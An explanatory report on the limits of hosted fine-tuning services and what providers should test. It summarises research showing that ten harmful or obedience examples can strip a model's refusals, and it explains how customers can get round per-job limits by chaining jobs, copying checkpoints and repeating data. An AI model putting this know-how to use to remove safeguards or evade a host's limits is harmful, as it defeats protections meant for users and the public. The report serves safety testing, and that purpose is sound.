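# Limits on hosted fine-tuning and what providers should test

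## What can a customer change through a hosted fine-tuning service?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. The developer first sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, using a smaller, chosen dataset. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write discharge notes in its house format, or a retailer might fine-tune one to sort complaints into its own categories.

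Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can fine-tune it. Many developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, so a customer who wants a modified version of such a model has to use a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training data, and the company that runs the service trains the model, keeps the weights, and lets the customer use the result over the internet. The service limits which models a customer may train, how much data they may use, how long they may train, and which settings they may choose. Since the company does not know in advance what its customers will train, it is unclear which modified models it can reasonably test for safety, or how much the limits narrow them down.

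### Prompting, hosted fine-tuning and released weights

Most people adapt a model by prompting, which means changing the text that accompanies each request. A prompt can hold instructions, background documents and a few worked examples. It changes the model's output but not its weights, so the model that answers is the same one the developer tested. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a post on the company's developer blog, argues for fine-tuning partly on the ground that prompts "do not change model behavior", which is wrong if taken literally.

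Fine-tuning has practical advantages over prompting. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Model optimization*, it can use more examples than fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), it allows shorter and therefore cheaper prompts, and it can make a small model good enough at one task to replace a larger one.

A developer can also release the weights outright. Anyone who downloads them can train on any text for as long as their hardware allows, and nobody can inspect the data or withdraw the resulting model. A host can do both. Microsoft, for instance, does not let customers download the models they fine-tune for its serverless deployments, although each model is for the exclusive use of the customer who trained it. Limits on a hosted service work only because the host keeps the weights, since a customer who could download them could continue training elsewhere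 without those limits.

### Developer, host and customer

The developer trained the original model, the host runs the fine-tuning service, and the customer submits training jobs. OpenAI is both developer and host for customers of its own platform. If a customer fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the host. "Provider" means the developer or the host when it doesn't matter which one does the testing.

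Microsoft runs the models on its own servers, with no runtime connection to the companies that supplied them, and does not send those companies customers' logs or content. OpenAI therefore can't easily tell how Microsoft's customers have changed its models. Microsoft evaluates the models that Azure, its cloud business, sells directly. It has not evaluated the others in its catalogue, including Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face hub. In both cases, it advises customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations.

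OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* notice, OpenAI closed the platform to first-time organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which may be after the service closes. The notice concerns OpenAI's own platform; as of May 2026, Microsoft still listed several OpenAI models for fine-tuning on its service.

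### One job from upload to deployment

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes four steps: build a dataset, upload it, create a job and evaluate the result. In its example, the training file has ten lines, each pairing a question about the weather in an American city with the desired response, a correctly formatted call to a weather-lookup function. The customer uploads the file, picks GPT-4.1 nano as the starting model and submits the job.

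The host usually screens the data before training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its service looks for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the job fails if the severity exceeds a fixed level. For reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, OpenAI starts screening when the customer starts the job, not at upload, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. A file that has passed can be used in later jobs without another wait.

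Training then proceeds in steps. At each step, the service takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The batch size is the number of examples per step, and an epoch is one full pass through the file. The learning-rate multiplier scales how far each step moves the weights. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives a job's learning rate as the rate from the model's original training multiplied by this number. OpenAI's sample job ran for ten epochs with a batch size of one and a multiplier of 1. Ten examples taken one at a time make ten steps per epoch, or a hundred in total.

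The job record also shows 1,700 trained tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 170 per epoch. Token passes, the number of tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs, are a rough measure of how much training a job involves. This job took about fifteen minutes from creation to completion.

The service saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch. It does this because long training can lead to overfitting, where a model memorises the examples instead of learning the pattern behind them, and an earlier copy may then be better. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs. On Microsoft's service, each checkpoint is a complete model that a customer can deploy or train further, so one supervised job can yield three different models.

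After training, the host tests the fine-tuned model. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and records only whether the customer may deploy it. If the model passes, the customer receives an identifier for it and sends it requests in much the same way as to the original model.

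A customer can also use the finished model as the starting model for another job, which Microsoft calls continuous fine-tuning. A sequence of such jobs is a chain. Chained jobs complicate any limit that applies to one job at a time.

### Three kinds of training

The weather example is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the supplied answers more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt x and example answer y, this means raising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over every token yₜ of every answer in the file.

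Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives an example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a forecast with temperatures, and the other says only that it is not particularly cold. Training pushes the model towards the first sort of answer and away from the second. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the new model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and higher values keep it closer. OpenAI recommends running a supervised job first and then a preference job on the resulting model, so chaining jobs is ordinary practice rather than a trick for getting round limits.

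In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or another model that scores answers. The service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI gives the example of a model that fills in security questionnaires about a fictional company. Half the score depends on whether the model picks the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half comes from GPT-4o, which grades the written explanation against the company's policy. The customer designs both the prompts and the grader, and what the model learns depends on both.

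### What a LoRA adapter changes

Adjusting every weight for every customer would be expensive, because each customer's version would be as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, and Microsoft uses it for its fine-tuning service. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

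W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank. Only B and A change during training, so the number of trained weights per matrix is r(d_in + d_out) instead of d_in × d_out. B starts at zero, which makes BA zero as well, and the model therefore begins exactly where the developer left it. (In practice the method also scales BA by a constant divided by r.)

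Take a matrix with three rows and three columns, and a rank of 1. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0, −0.1). Their product is

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| row 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trained numbers can change a table of nine, but every row of the change must be a multiple of the same row. The saving grows with the size of the table. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical dimension and 8 as a rank. A square matrix of that size has 16,777,216 weights, and its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred customised models would then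 take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies, which is a useful saving for a host with many customers.

A small adapter can change a model's behaviour a lot. The rank restricts the pattern of the change to the weights, but the formula doesn't limit the size of the numbers in B and A. How far those numbers move depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a task, although its matrices had a full rank of 12,288. If the adapter covers all the matrices, then as the rank rises, LoRA becomes able to make roughly the same changes as training the whole model.

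### Lost refusals and added capability

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal behaviour, its trained tendency to decline harmful requests, without teaching it anything new. For example, an ordinary chat model will probably refuse to explain how to shoplift, even though it could describe the methods. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that customers can weaken safety training unintentionally, because training on benign and commonly used datasets also degraded it, though less than deliberate attempts did. That work dates from when OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo for fine-tuning, so its numbers may not carry over to current models.

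Fine-tuning can also make a model better at a task. OpenAI describes how a customer can train a smaller model on a large model's answers until the smaller one performs similarly on that task. The training data add competence that the small model lacked, or at least did not show. Reinforcement fine-tuning works more by amplifying what a model can already do. OpenAI warns that it cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate on a task, because there are no successes to reward. In practice, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has added a capability or brought out an existing one. Testers use the word "elicitation" for trying to bring out the most a model can do, including through fine-tuning.

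Lost refusals and added capability call for different tests. A tester measures refusals by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. Measuring capability means setting difficult tasks and grading the work, while making sure that refusals do not lower the score. Removing refusals exposes, at most, what the model could already do, so a developer that has thoroughly tested a version without refusal training has a fair idea of how bad the outcome can get. Tests of the original model can't set a similar limit on added capability, which depends on the customers' data and how long they train. A single fine-tuning job can have both effects, and providers should worry most about a model that has become better at a dangerous task and no longer refuses to do it.

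### The permitted envelope

Let F(m, D, s) denote the model produced by training a starting model m on data D with method and settings s. The permitted envelope is the set of all modified models a customer could produce within the service's limits. It includes F(m, D, s) for every combination the service accepts, as well as the checkpoints the service saves during training. If the service allows chained jobs, any model in the envelope can be the starting model for another job, and the resulting models are also in the envelope. The effective envelope is the set of models that remain after checks on training data and finished models exclude some of them.

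Nobody could list all the members of this set. The settings may take only a modest number of values, but D can be any text that meets the rules on format and size, and the host sees a given D only when a customer submits it. The unmodified model is a single point in the set (with LoRA, the point at which BA is zero). A provider that tests only that model has not tested what its fine-tuning customers intend to run, and the 2023 experiments give reason to doubt that its good results survive even well-meant training.

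A provider has to choose which modifications to test. In worst-case assessment, it looks for the most dangerous modification that the limits allow, as a determined attacker would. In typical-job assessment, it trains the kinds of models customers ordinarily request, such as weather-lookup assistants and complaint sorters, and checks whether they are still safe. Under very tight limits, the two assessments would give similar results, because even the worst permitted job could not change a model much.

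## What limits do the services set, and how much do they allow in total?

The range of models that customers may train depends on the limits each company publishes, and not all of these limits are binding. If a job exceeds a hard limit, the service rejects it or the job fails. A quota works the same way, except that the customer can ask for more. A default applies only when the customer leaves a setting alone, and customers are free to ignore a recommendation. For several settings, the companies publish no maximum. Only hard limits and quotas restrict which models customers may train, though defaults and recommendations probably have more influence on what most customers train.

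Of the three inputs to F(m, D, s), the services restrict the starting model m most tightly. They restrict the settings s unevenly, and they restrict the data D mainly by size, apart from content checks.

### Which models customers can train

Microsoft listed eleven models for fine-tuning as of May 21, 2026. Five are OpenAI chat models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. All five support supervised fine-tuning, and all but GPT-4o mini also support preference fine-tuning. Two more, GPT-5 and the reasoning model o4-mini (which works through a problem at length before answering), support only reinforcement fine-tuning. GPT-5 was in private preview, so Microsoft chose which customers could use it. The remaining four are open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which customers could also download and train without Microsoft's limits.

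GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model on that list, but customers could already prompt newer ones. Microsoft's quotas for ordinary use, published on March 13, 2026, covered models up to GPT-5.4. The restriction to reinforcement fine-tuning also matters, because that method helps little with tasks at which the model always fails.

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Only organisations that already use fine-tuned models can still train new ones, and only until January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for this in its notice, so cost, low demand and safety are all possible explanations. On the same page, it does explain some other retirements. It withdrew one group of old GPT models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and it cited declining usage for another group. The notice covers self-serve fine-tuning, which leaves open whether OpenAI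 will still train models for particular customers by arrangement.

The wind-down reduces the number of people who can explore what the services allow, but organisations that still have access face no tighter settings. The retirement of old models then removes some of the options. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI is due to shut down the fine-tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the model in OpenAI's own weather-lookup example.

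Google offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Its documentation of December 5, 2025, covers five models, the strongest of which is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, as of July 29, 2026, trains Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Google evidently accepts at least one newer model, whose limits may differ. Google's supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the supplied answers, not on its reasoning, and Google suggests turning reasoning off or down when using the tuned model.

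AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs Bedrock, a platform that hosts models from several developers. As of July 30, 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed four of Amazon's own Nova language models, seven of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, as models customers could train, along with a few image and embedding models. The Claude 3 Haiku entry was already out of date. Bedrock offered to train that model only in Oregon, where it became a "Legacy" model on March 10, 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Legacy models accept no new fine-tuning jobs. Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life in Oregon on September 10. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model remains available in six other regions until November, but AWS does not list any of them for training.

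Four of the seven Llama models reached end of life in Oregon on July 7, 2026, and the other three became Legacy models on September 30. The four Nova models are now the only language models on the list that accept new jobs.

A tutorial on Anthropic's website seems to contradict this, but AWS's list of models available for training is better evidence for what Bedrock accepts, and it does not include Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock*, Hershey (2024) explains how to submit a training job. The title and text refer to Claude 3 Haiku, but the code uses Claude Haiku 4.5. The tutorial came out on August 19, 2024, and that model's identifier contains the date October 1, 2025, so somebody must have edited the code afterwards, most likely while replacing old model names throughout the site. The code also sends the job to AWS's Virginia region, where AWS does not list any Claude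 model for training.

Customers could fine-tune Claude on Bedrock without special arrangements for about sixteen months, starting in November 2024, when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability. Before that, from early 2024, AWS's own experts helped customers fine-tune Claude models. If such private arrangements continue, a public list would not show them.

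| Service | Date of documentation | Language models open to new jobs | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and others, for existing customers until January 6, 2027 | Supervised, preference, reinforcement |
| Microsoft | May 21, 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families | Supervised; preference for all but GPT-4o mini |
| | | o4-mini; GPT-5 (private preview) | Reinforcement |
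| | | Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b (public preview) | Supervised |
| Google Cloud | December 5, 2025, and July 29, 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 3.5 Flash (in sample code) | Supervised |
| AWS | July 30, 2026, updated with later retirements | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro; no Claude model | Supervised |

Because of these restrictions, customers can't use these services to fine-tune the strongest models of several developers. A provider that wants to know how dangerous a modified model could become can start from the strongest model it offers for fine-tuning, which may be a year or more behind the best one it sells.

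### Limits on a single job

AWS is the most explicit about settings. As of June 3, 2026, its *Custom model hyperparameters* gives a minimum, a maximum and a default for almost every setting. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for submitting a job, is the least explicit. Customers can enter "auto" or a number for the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier, and OpenAI lists no maximum for any of them, though the service may still reject an extreme value.

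Bedrock's data limits come from two further documents. AWS's *Model requirements for training and validation datasets*, from January 2026, has figures that match Claude 3 Haiku. An unofficial copy of AWS's *Preparing data for fine-tuning Understanding models*, from June 2025, gives 8 to 20,000 examples and a context length of 32,000 tokens for Nova Micro and Nova Lite. The Nova figures are provisional because AWS may have changed them.

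In the table, "unpublished" means the company's documentation gives no maximum for the setting. The Claude 3 Haiku column is historical, but it shows what AWS allowed for a Claude model.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google Cloud, Gemini | AWS, Nova | AWS, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | August 2026 | March 13 and May 21, 2026 | December 5, 2025, and July 29, 2026 | June 2025 and June 3, 2026 | January 18 and June 3, 2026 |
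| Fewest examples | 10 (hard); 50 (recommended) | 10 (hard); 50 (recommended) | 100–500 (recommended) | 8 (hard) | 32 (hard) |
| Most data | Unpublished | 512 MB per file (hard) | 10 million text examples; 1 GB per file; 131,072 tokens per example (all hard) | 20,000 examples (hard) | 10,000 examples (quota); 32,000 tokens per example; 10 GB (both hard) |
| Token passes per job | Unpublished | 2 billion (hard) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
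| Epochs | Unpublished | Unpublished | Set from dataset size (default); maximum unpublished | 1–5 (hard); 2 (default) | 1–10 (hard); 2 (default) |
| Learning rate | Multiplier; maximum unpublished | Multiplier; 0.02–0.2 (recommended); maximum unpublished | Multiplier; 1 (default); maximum unpublished | 0.000001–0.0001 (hard); 0.00001 (default) | Multiplier; 0.1–2 (hard); 1 (default) |
| Batch size | Unpublished | 256 at most (hard) | Not among the settings | Not among the settings | 4–256 (hard); 32 (default) |
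| Adapter size | Not among the settings | LoRA; rank unpublished | Up to 8, or up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite (hard) | Not among the settings | Not among the settings |

Some of the hard limits may not be fixed. Microsoft calls its figures "default quotas and limits" and warns that they can change. It also has a form for requesting more quota, but doesn't say whether a request could raise the training limit. The table lists the 2 billion figure as a hard limit because a job that exceeds it doesn't run unless Microsoft has agreed to an exception.

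Learning-rate multipliers are hard to compare between companies because Microsoft multiplies the rate from the model's original training, whereas Google multiplies a rate that it recommends for the job. Google's default multiplier is 1, and Microsoft recommends at most 0.2, but a multiplier of 1 doesn't necessarily mean larger steps at Microsoft than at Google. For Nova, AWS uses the learning rate itself instead of a multiplier and allows rates up to ten times the default.

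Google is the only one of the four that lets customers choose the adapter size, which probably means LoRA rank. If so, an adapter for the square matrix with 4,096 rows in the earlier example has 8,192 trained weights at size 1 and 131,072 at size 16, which is still less than 1% of the number of weights in the matrix. Google advises that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

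The companies mostly explain their settings in terms of quality and cost. AWS warns that more epochs cost more and that a high learning rate can make training unstable. Google chose its defaults by measuring output quality, and Microsoft suggests a smaller learning rate to avoid overfitting. Some of the permitted ranges are so wide that they can hardly do more than catch typing errors. For the Llama 3.1 models, AWS accepted a learning rate of up to 0.1, a thousand times the default. For two of its older Titan text models, it lists a maximum of 1, or 100,000 times the default. Training at such rates would probably make a model useless long before it made the model dangerous.

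If a company set a limit for commercial reasons, it may loosen that limit without asking anyone responsible for safety. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the current numbers as a safety boundary in testing unless the provider has committed to keeping them. When the maximums are unpublished, outside evaluators also can't identify the worst permitted settings, although the host knows what its own system accepts.

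A job on Microsoft's service can also produce more models than one would expect from its settings. A customer can pause a running job on an OpenAI model at any time after the first step, then deploy the resulting checkpoint once Microsoft's safety evaluations are complete. The service therefore allows customers to deploy models from partway through an epoch as well as the ones it saves at the end of each.

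### How much training fits in one job

Token passes, or T for short, put the limits on data and epochs into one number. Microsoft requires T to be no more than 2 billion. It also limits a file to 512 MB, or 200 MB if the customer uploads it through the website. English text takes very roughly four bytes per token, so a full 512 MB file holds about 128 million tokens, and the job can run for

2,000,000,000 ÷ 128,000,000 ≈ 16 epochs.

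The exact number depends on the language and on how much of the file is formatting. A smaller file allows more epochs within the limit. If a customer follows the advice to start with 50 examples, and each has 500 tokens, the file has 25,000 tokens and the 2-billion limit would allow 80,000 epochs. The service may not accept that many, but the published limit on token passes doesn't prevent it.

Ordinary jobs fall far below the limit. OpenAI's weather example used 1,700 token passes, about a millionth of what Microsoft allows. The job with 50 examples would use 75,000 if it ran for three epochs, or about 1/27,000 of the limit. With 5,000 such examples, it would use 7.5 million, less than half a percent. Microsoft warns that ten examples, the minimum, are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That warning is about getting good results on a task, not about how few examples it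 takes to weaken refusals.

Google's customers will usually reach the file-size limit well before the limit on the number of examples. Ten million examples in a 1 GB file would leave 100 bytes for each, or about 25 tokens, and formatting would use up much of that. Only about 1,900 examples of the maximum length would fit. Either way, a full file holds about 250 million tokens, roughly twice as many as a full file at Microsoft. Google publishes no maximum for epochs, so the total for a job cannot be calculated. It charges by the token pass, though, so customers have a financial reason to limit the number of epochs.

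Nova's provisional data limits allow 20,000 examples × 32,000 tokens × 5 epochs, or 3.2 billion token passes, unless a file-size limit lowers the total. The limits for Claude 3 Haiku allowed the same total, with 10,000 examples × 32,000 tokens × 10 epochs. Both totals are somewhat higher than what Microsoft allows, but of the same order of magnitude.

Customers can get around Nova's limit of five epochs by copying their data. AWS's *Selecting hyperparameters* recommends this for datasets of fewer than a thousand examples, where five epochs may not be enough. If each example appears twice in the file, the model sees it ten times in five epochs. If a customer repeated each of 100 examples 200 times, the file would reach 20,000 lines, and the model would see each example 1,000 times. AWS's limits therefore allow at most 100,000 presentations of an example per job, and customers can choose how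 to divide these between different examples and repeats. A tester who assumed that models see each example at most five times would miss every model trained in this way, including those of customers who had followed AWS's advice.

T measures only the volume of training. Two jobs with the same T can change a model by very different amounts if one uses ten times the learning rate, and the content of the data also matters. A limit on T restricts how much a customer can train, but the provider still has to find out by experiment how far the model can change within that limit.

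### Chained jobs

All the limits so far apply to one job, and each new job in a chain brings a fresh allowance. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept chained jobs, although Microsoft does so only for OpenAI models and not for the open-weight ones. Microsoft permits 100 training jobs per resource (a resource is roughly one instance of the service in a customer's account), and a chain of 100 jobs at the maximum size would involve

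100 × 2 billion = 200 billion token passes.

The customer could use different data for each job. A hundred full files hold about 12.8 billion tokens, and the model could train on each file nearly 16 times. Microsoft limits the files in a resource to 1 GB in total, but customers can delete old files to make room for new ones. They can also change the method or the learning rate between jobs.

A Microsoft subscription can have 30 resources in each region, which allows 3,000 jobs and 6 trillion token passes per region. Jobs in separate resources would ordinarily produce separate models, but Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between resources, and even between subscriptions. If the new resource accepts a copied checkpoint as a starting model, as the original resource would, training of the same model can continue there. Microsoft also states that it enforces quotas per subscription, not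 per organisation, so a company with several subscriptions gets a separate allowance for each. The published limits therefore set no maximum for the amount of training an organisation can apply to one model.

Chaining may also relax the limit on adapter size. Suppose the host adds each finished adapter to the weights before it starts the next job with a new one. After k jobs the matrix is

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ.

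Each product has a rank of at most r, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the total change after k jobs can have a rank of up to k × r. With r = 8, a hundred jobs could change a matrix by up to rank 800. If the host instead continues to train the same adapter, the rank never exceeds 8. Microsoft does not say in its guide which it does. A provider that relies on a low rank to limit what customers can change should check which method its own system uses.

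In practice, time restricts a chain more than the quotas do. Each job has to wait for the one before it, so running jobs in parallel does not help. Microsoft stops any job after 720 hours (30 days). A job that used its full token allowance in that time would process about 770 tokens per second, and a hundred such jobs in a row would take more than eight years, longer than most models remain available. Microsoft says jobs usually take minutes to hours, but those jobs are much smaller than the maximum. On OpenAI's own platform, any chain has to end by January 6, 2027.

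Cost also limits how much a customer can fine-tune, and the host would presumably notice hundreds of enormous jobs from one customer. But these limits depend on the customer's budget and the host's attention, so they are weaker than a rule built into the service and much less useful for deciding in advance which models to test.

A host could limit the total training a model receives across successive jobs without much difficulty. OpenAI's job record includes the starting model and the number of trained tokens. On Microsoft's service, the name of a fine-tuned model contains the identifier of the job that made it. With such records, a host could trace the earlier jobs behind a model, add up their trained tokens and refuse a new job that would take the total over a fixed amount. Testers need a limit of this kind, which applies to the model rather than to each job. Under the present rules, a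 test of the largest permitted job doesn't cover further fine-tuning of the resulting model.

### From token passes to compute

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, makes it possible to compare fine-tuning with other kinds of training. It is also the unit in which some laws set their thresholds. A common rule of thumb for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of weights and T the number of token passes. The 6 comes from the work that each weight causes for each token. When the model processes a token, it performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model. This takes about two operations per weight to carry the error signal back from layer to layer, and another two to calculate how each weight should change.

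OpenAI does not reveal in its fine-tuning guides how many weights its models have, so any estimate needs an assumption. For a model with 100 billion weights, one job at Microsoft's maximum size would require

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹

operations, usually written as 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations). If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do, N should include only those, and the result will be smaller.

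LoRA needs somewhat less compute because it doesn't calculate changes for the frozen weights, although the error signal still has to travel back through the entire model. This saves most of the last two operations, which lowers the factor from 6 to a little over 4 and the estimate for a full job to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table uses the factor of 6, so its figures are too high for LoRA.

| Training | Token passes | Compute for 100 billion weights (FLOP) |
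|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weather example | 1,700 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 examples of 500 tokens, 3 epochs | 75,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5,000 examples of 500 tokens, 3 epochs | 7.5 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| One full 512 MB file, 1 epoch | 128 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Microsoft's limit for one job | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 100 chained jobs at the limit | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 3,000 chained jobs at the limit | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

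The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than three billion, and Microsoft's published quotas permit everything in between. (The weather example used GPT-4.1 nano, which probably has far fewer than 100 billion weights, so its true compute was even lower.) Testing the largest permitted job is therefore very different from testing a typical one. The difference should matter more for added capability, which may take a lot of data and training, than for lost refusals, which may take very little.

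Microsoft's formula probably understates the work in reinforcement fine-tuning by a wide margin. It counts the tokens in the training file, but the file contains only prompts, and the model writes the answers during training. Take a hypothetical file of 1,000 prompts with 200 tokens each. The formula counts one epoch as 200,000 token passes. If the service samples eight answers per prompt and each answer, including the reasoning, runs to 5,000 tokens, the model generates 40 million tokens, or 200 times as many as the formula counts. Microsoft may have separate limits for such jobs. But GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's list, can be fine-tuned only this way, so the 2-billion limit is a poor guide to how much training a customer could give it.

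## How do data, epochs, learning rate and adapter size affect refusal behaviour?

The published limits allow jobs that differ in size by a factor of billions, but even a small job can damage a model's refusals. In 2023, researchers removed most of a commercial model's refusals with ten training examples. The content of the examples mattered far more than their number. Epochs, learning rate and adapter size probably matter too, but the evidence on them is less complete and some of it conflicts.

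In most of the experiments, researchers fine-tune a model, send it a fixed list of harmful requests, and have a second model judge the answers. The harm rate is the share of answers the judge marks as harmful. Each group tends to use its own list and judge, so harm rates are comparable within an experiment but not between experiments.

### The 2023 experiments

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They used three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers; examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience to the user first; and ordinary data, mainly from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers.

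They then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score before and after training. The rates before training vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

| Training data | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
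|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five training steps on Llama-2. Increasing the number of examples from ten to a hundred raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate by just three percentage points. Llama-2's harm rate rose sharply between ten and fifty examples, but not between fifty and a hundred. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively shallow changes to a model, which would explain why so little further training can undo them.

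### Newer models

Newer open-weight models do not seem to hold up better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these results should remain relevant after OpenAI retires the fine-tuned versions of that model, which it is about to do. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, also trained undefended models on ten harmful examples with LoRA. Attacks on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, then succeeded more than 70% of the time on three sets of adversarial prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba did similarly badly.

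Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 100 harmful examples. After five epochs, the harm rate was above 95% for all three. Their paper promotes a defence, so they had a reason to choose conditions in which undefended models do badly. But earlier work also found that fine-tuning could remove safeguards from larger models. According to Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one group removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and another used LoRA to cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1% in models with up to 70 billion weights.

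Fine-tuning on ordinary data may now weaken refusals less on a hosted service than it did in 2023. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, and the resulting models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. When they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on the same data themselves, both fulfilled substantially more. They suspect that OpenAI had added protections, either during training or when the model answers, but couldn't tell which. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini still produced some abusive answers of a kind they had not seen from the original.

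Experiments on open models therefore probably overstate how much a benign fine-tuning job weakens a hosted model's refusals. Providers can check this by fine-tuning the same model with and without their protections, which outside researchers can't do.

### Can a cap on dataset size protect refusals?

OpenAI and Microsoft require at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job. If ten harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, no practical cap on dataset size will prevent it, because a cap low enough to block ten-example files would make the service useless to almost everyone.

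This argument seems right to the extent that the model is about as fragile as GPT-3.5 Turbo was and the harmful examples get past the host's checks. The experiments on open models make the first premise likely, though a provider should still test it on the models it offers, such as GPT-4.1. The second premise does not depend on size, because checks that catch the examples protect the model with or without a cap.

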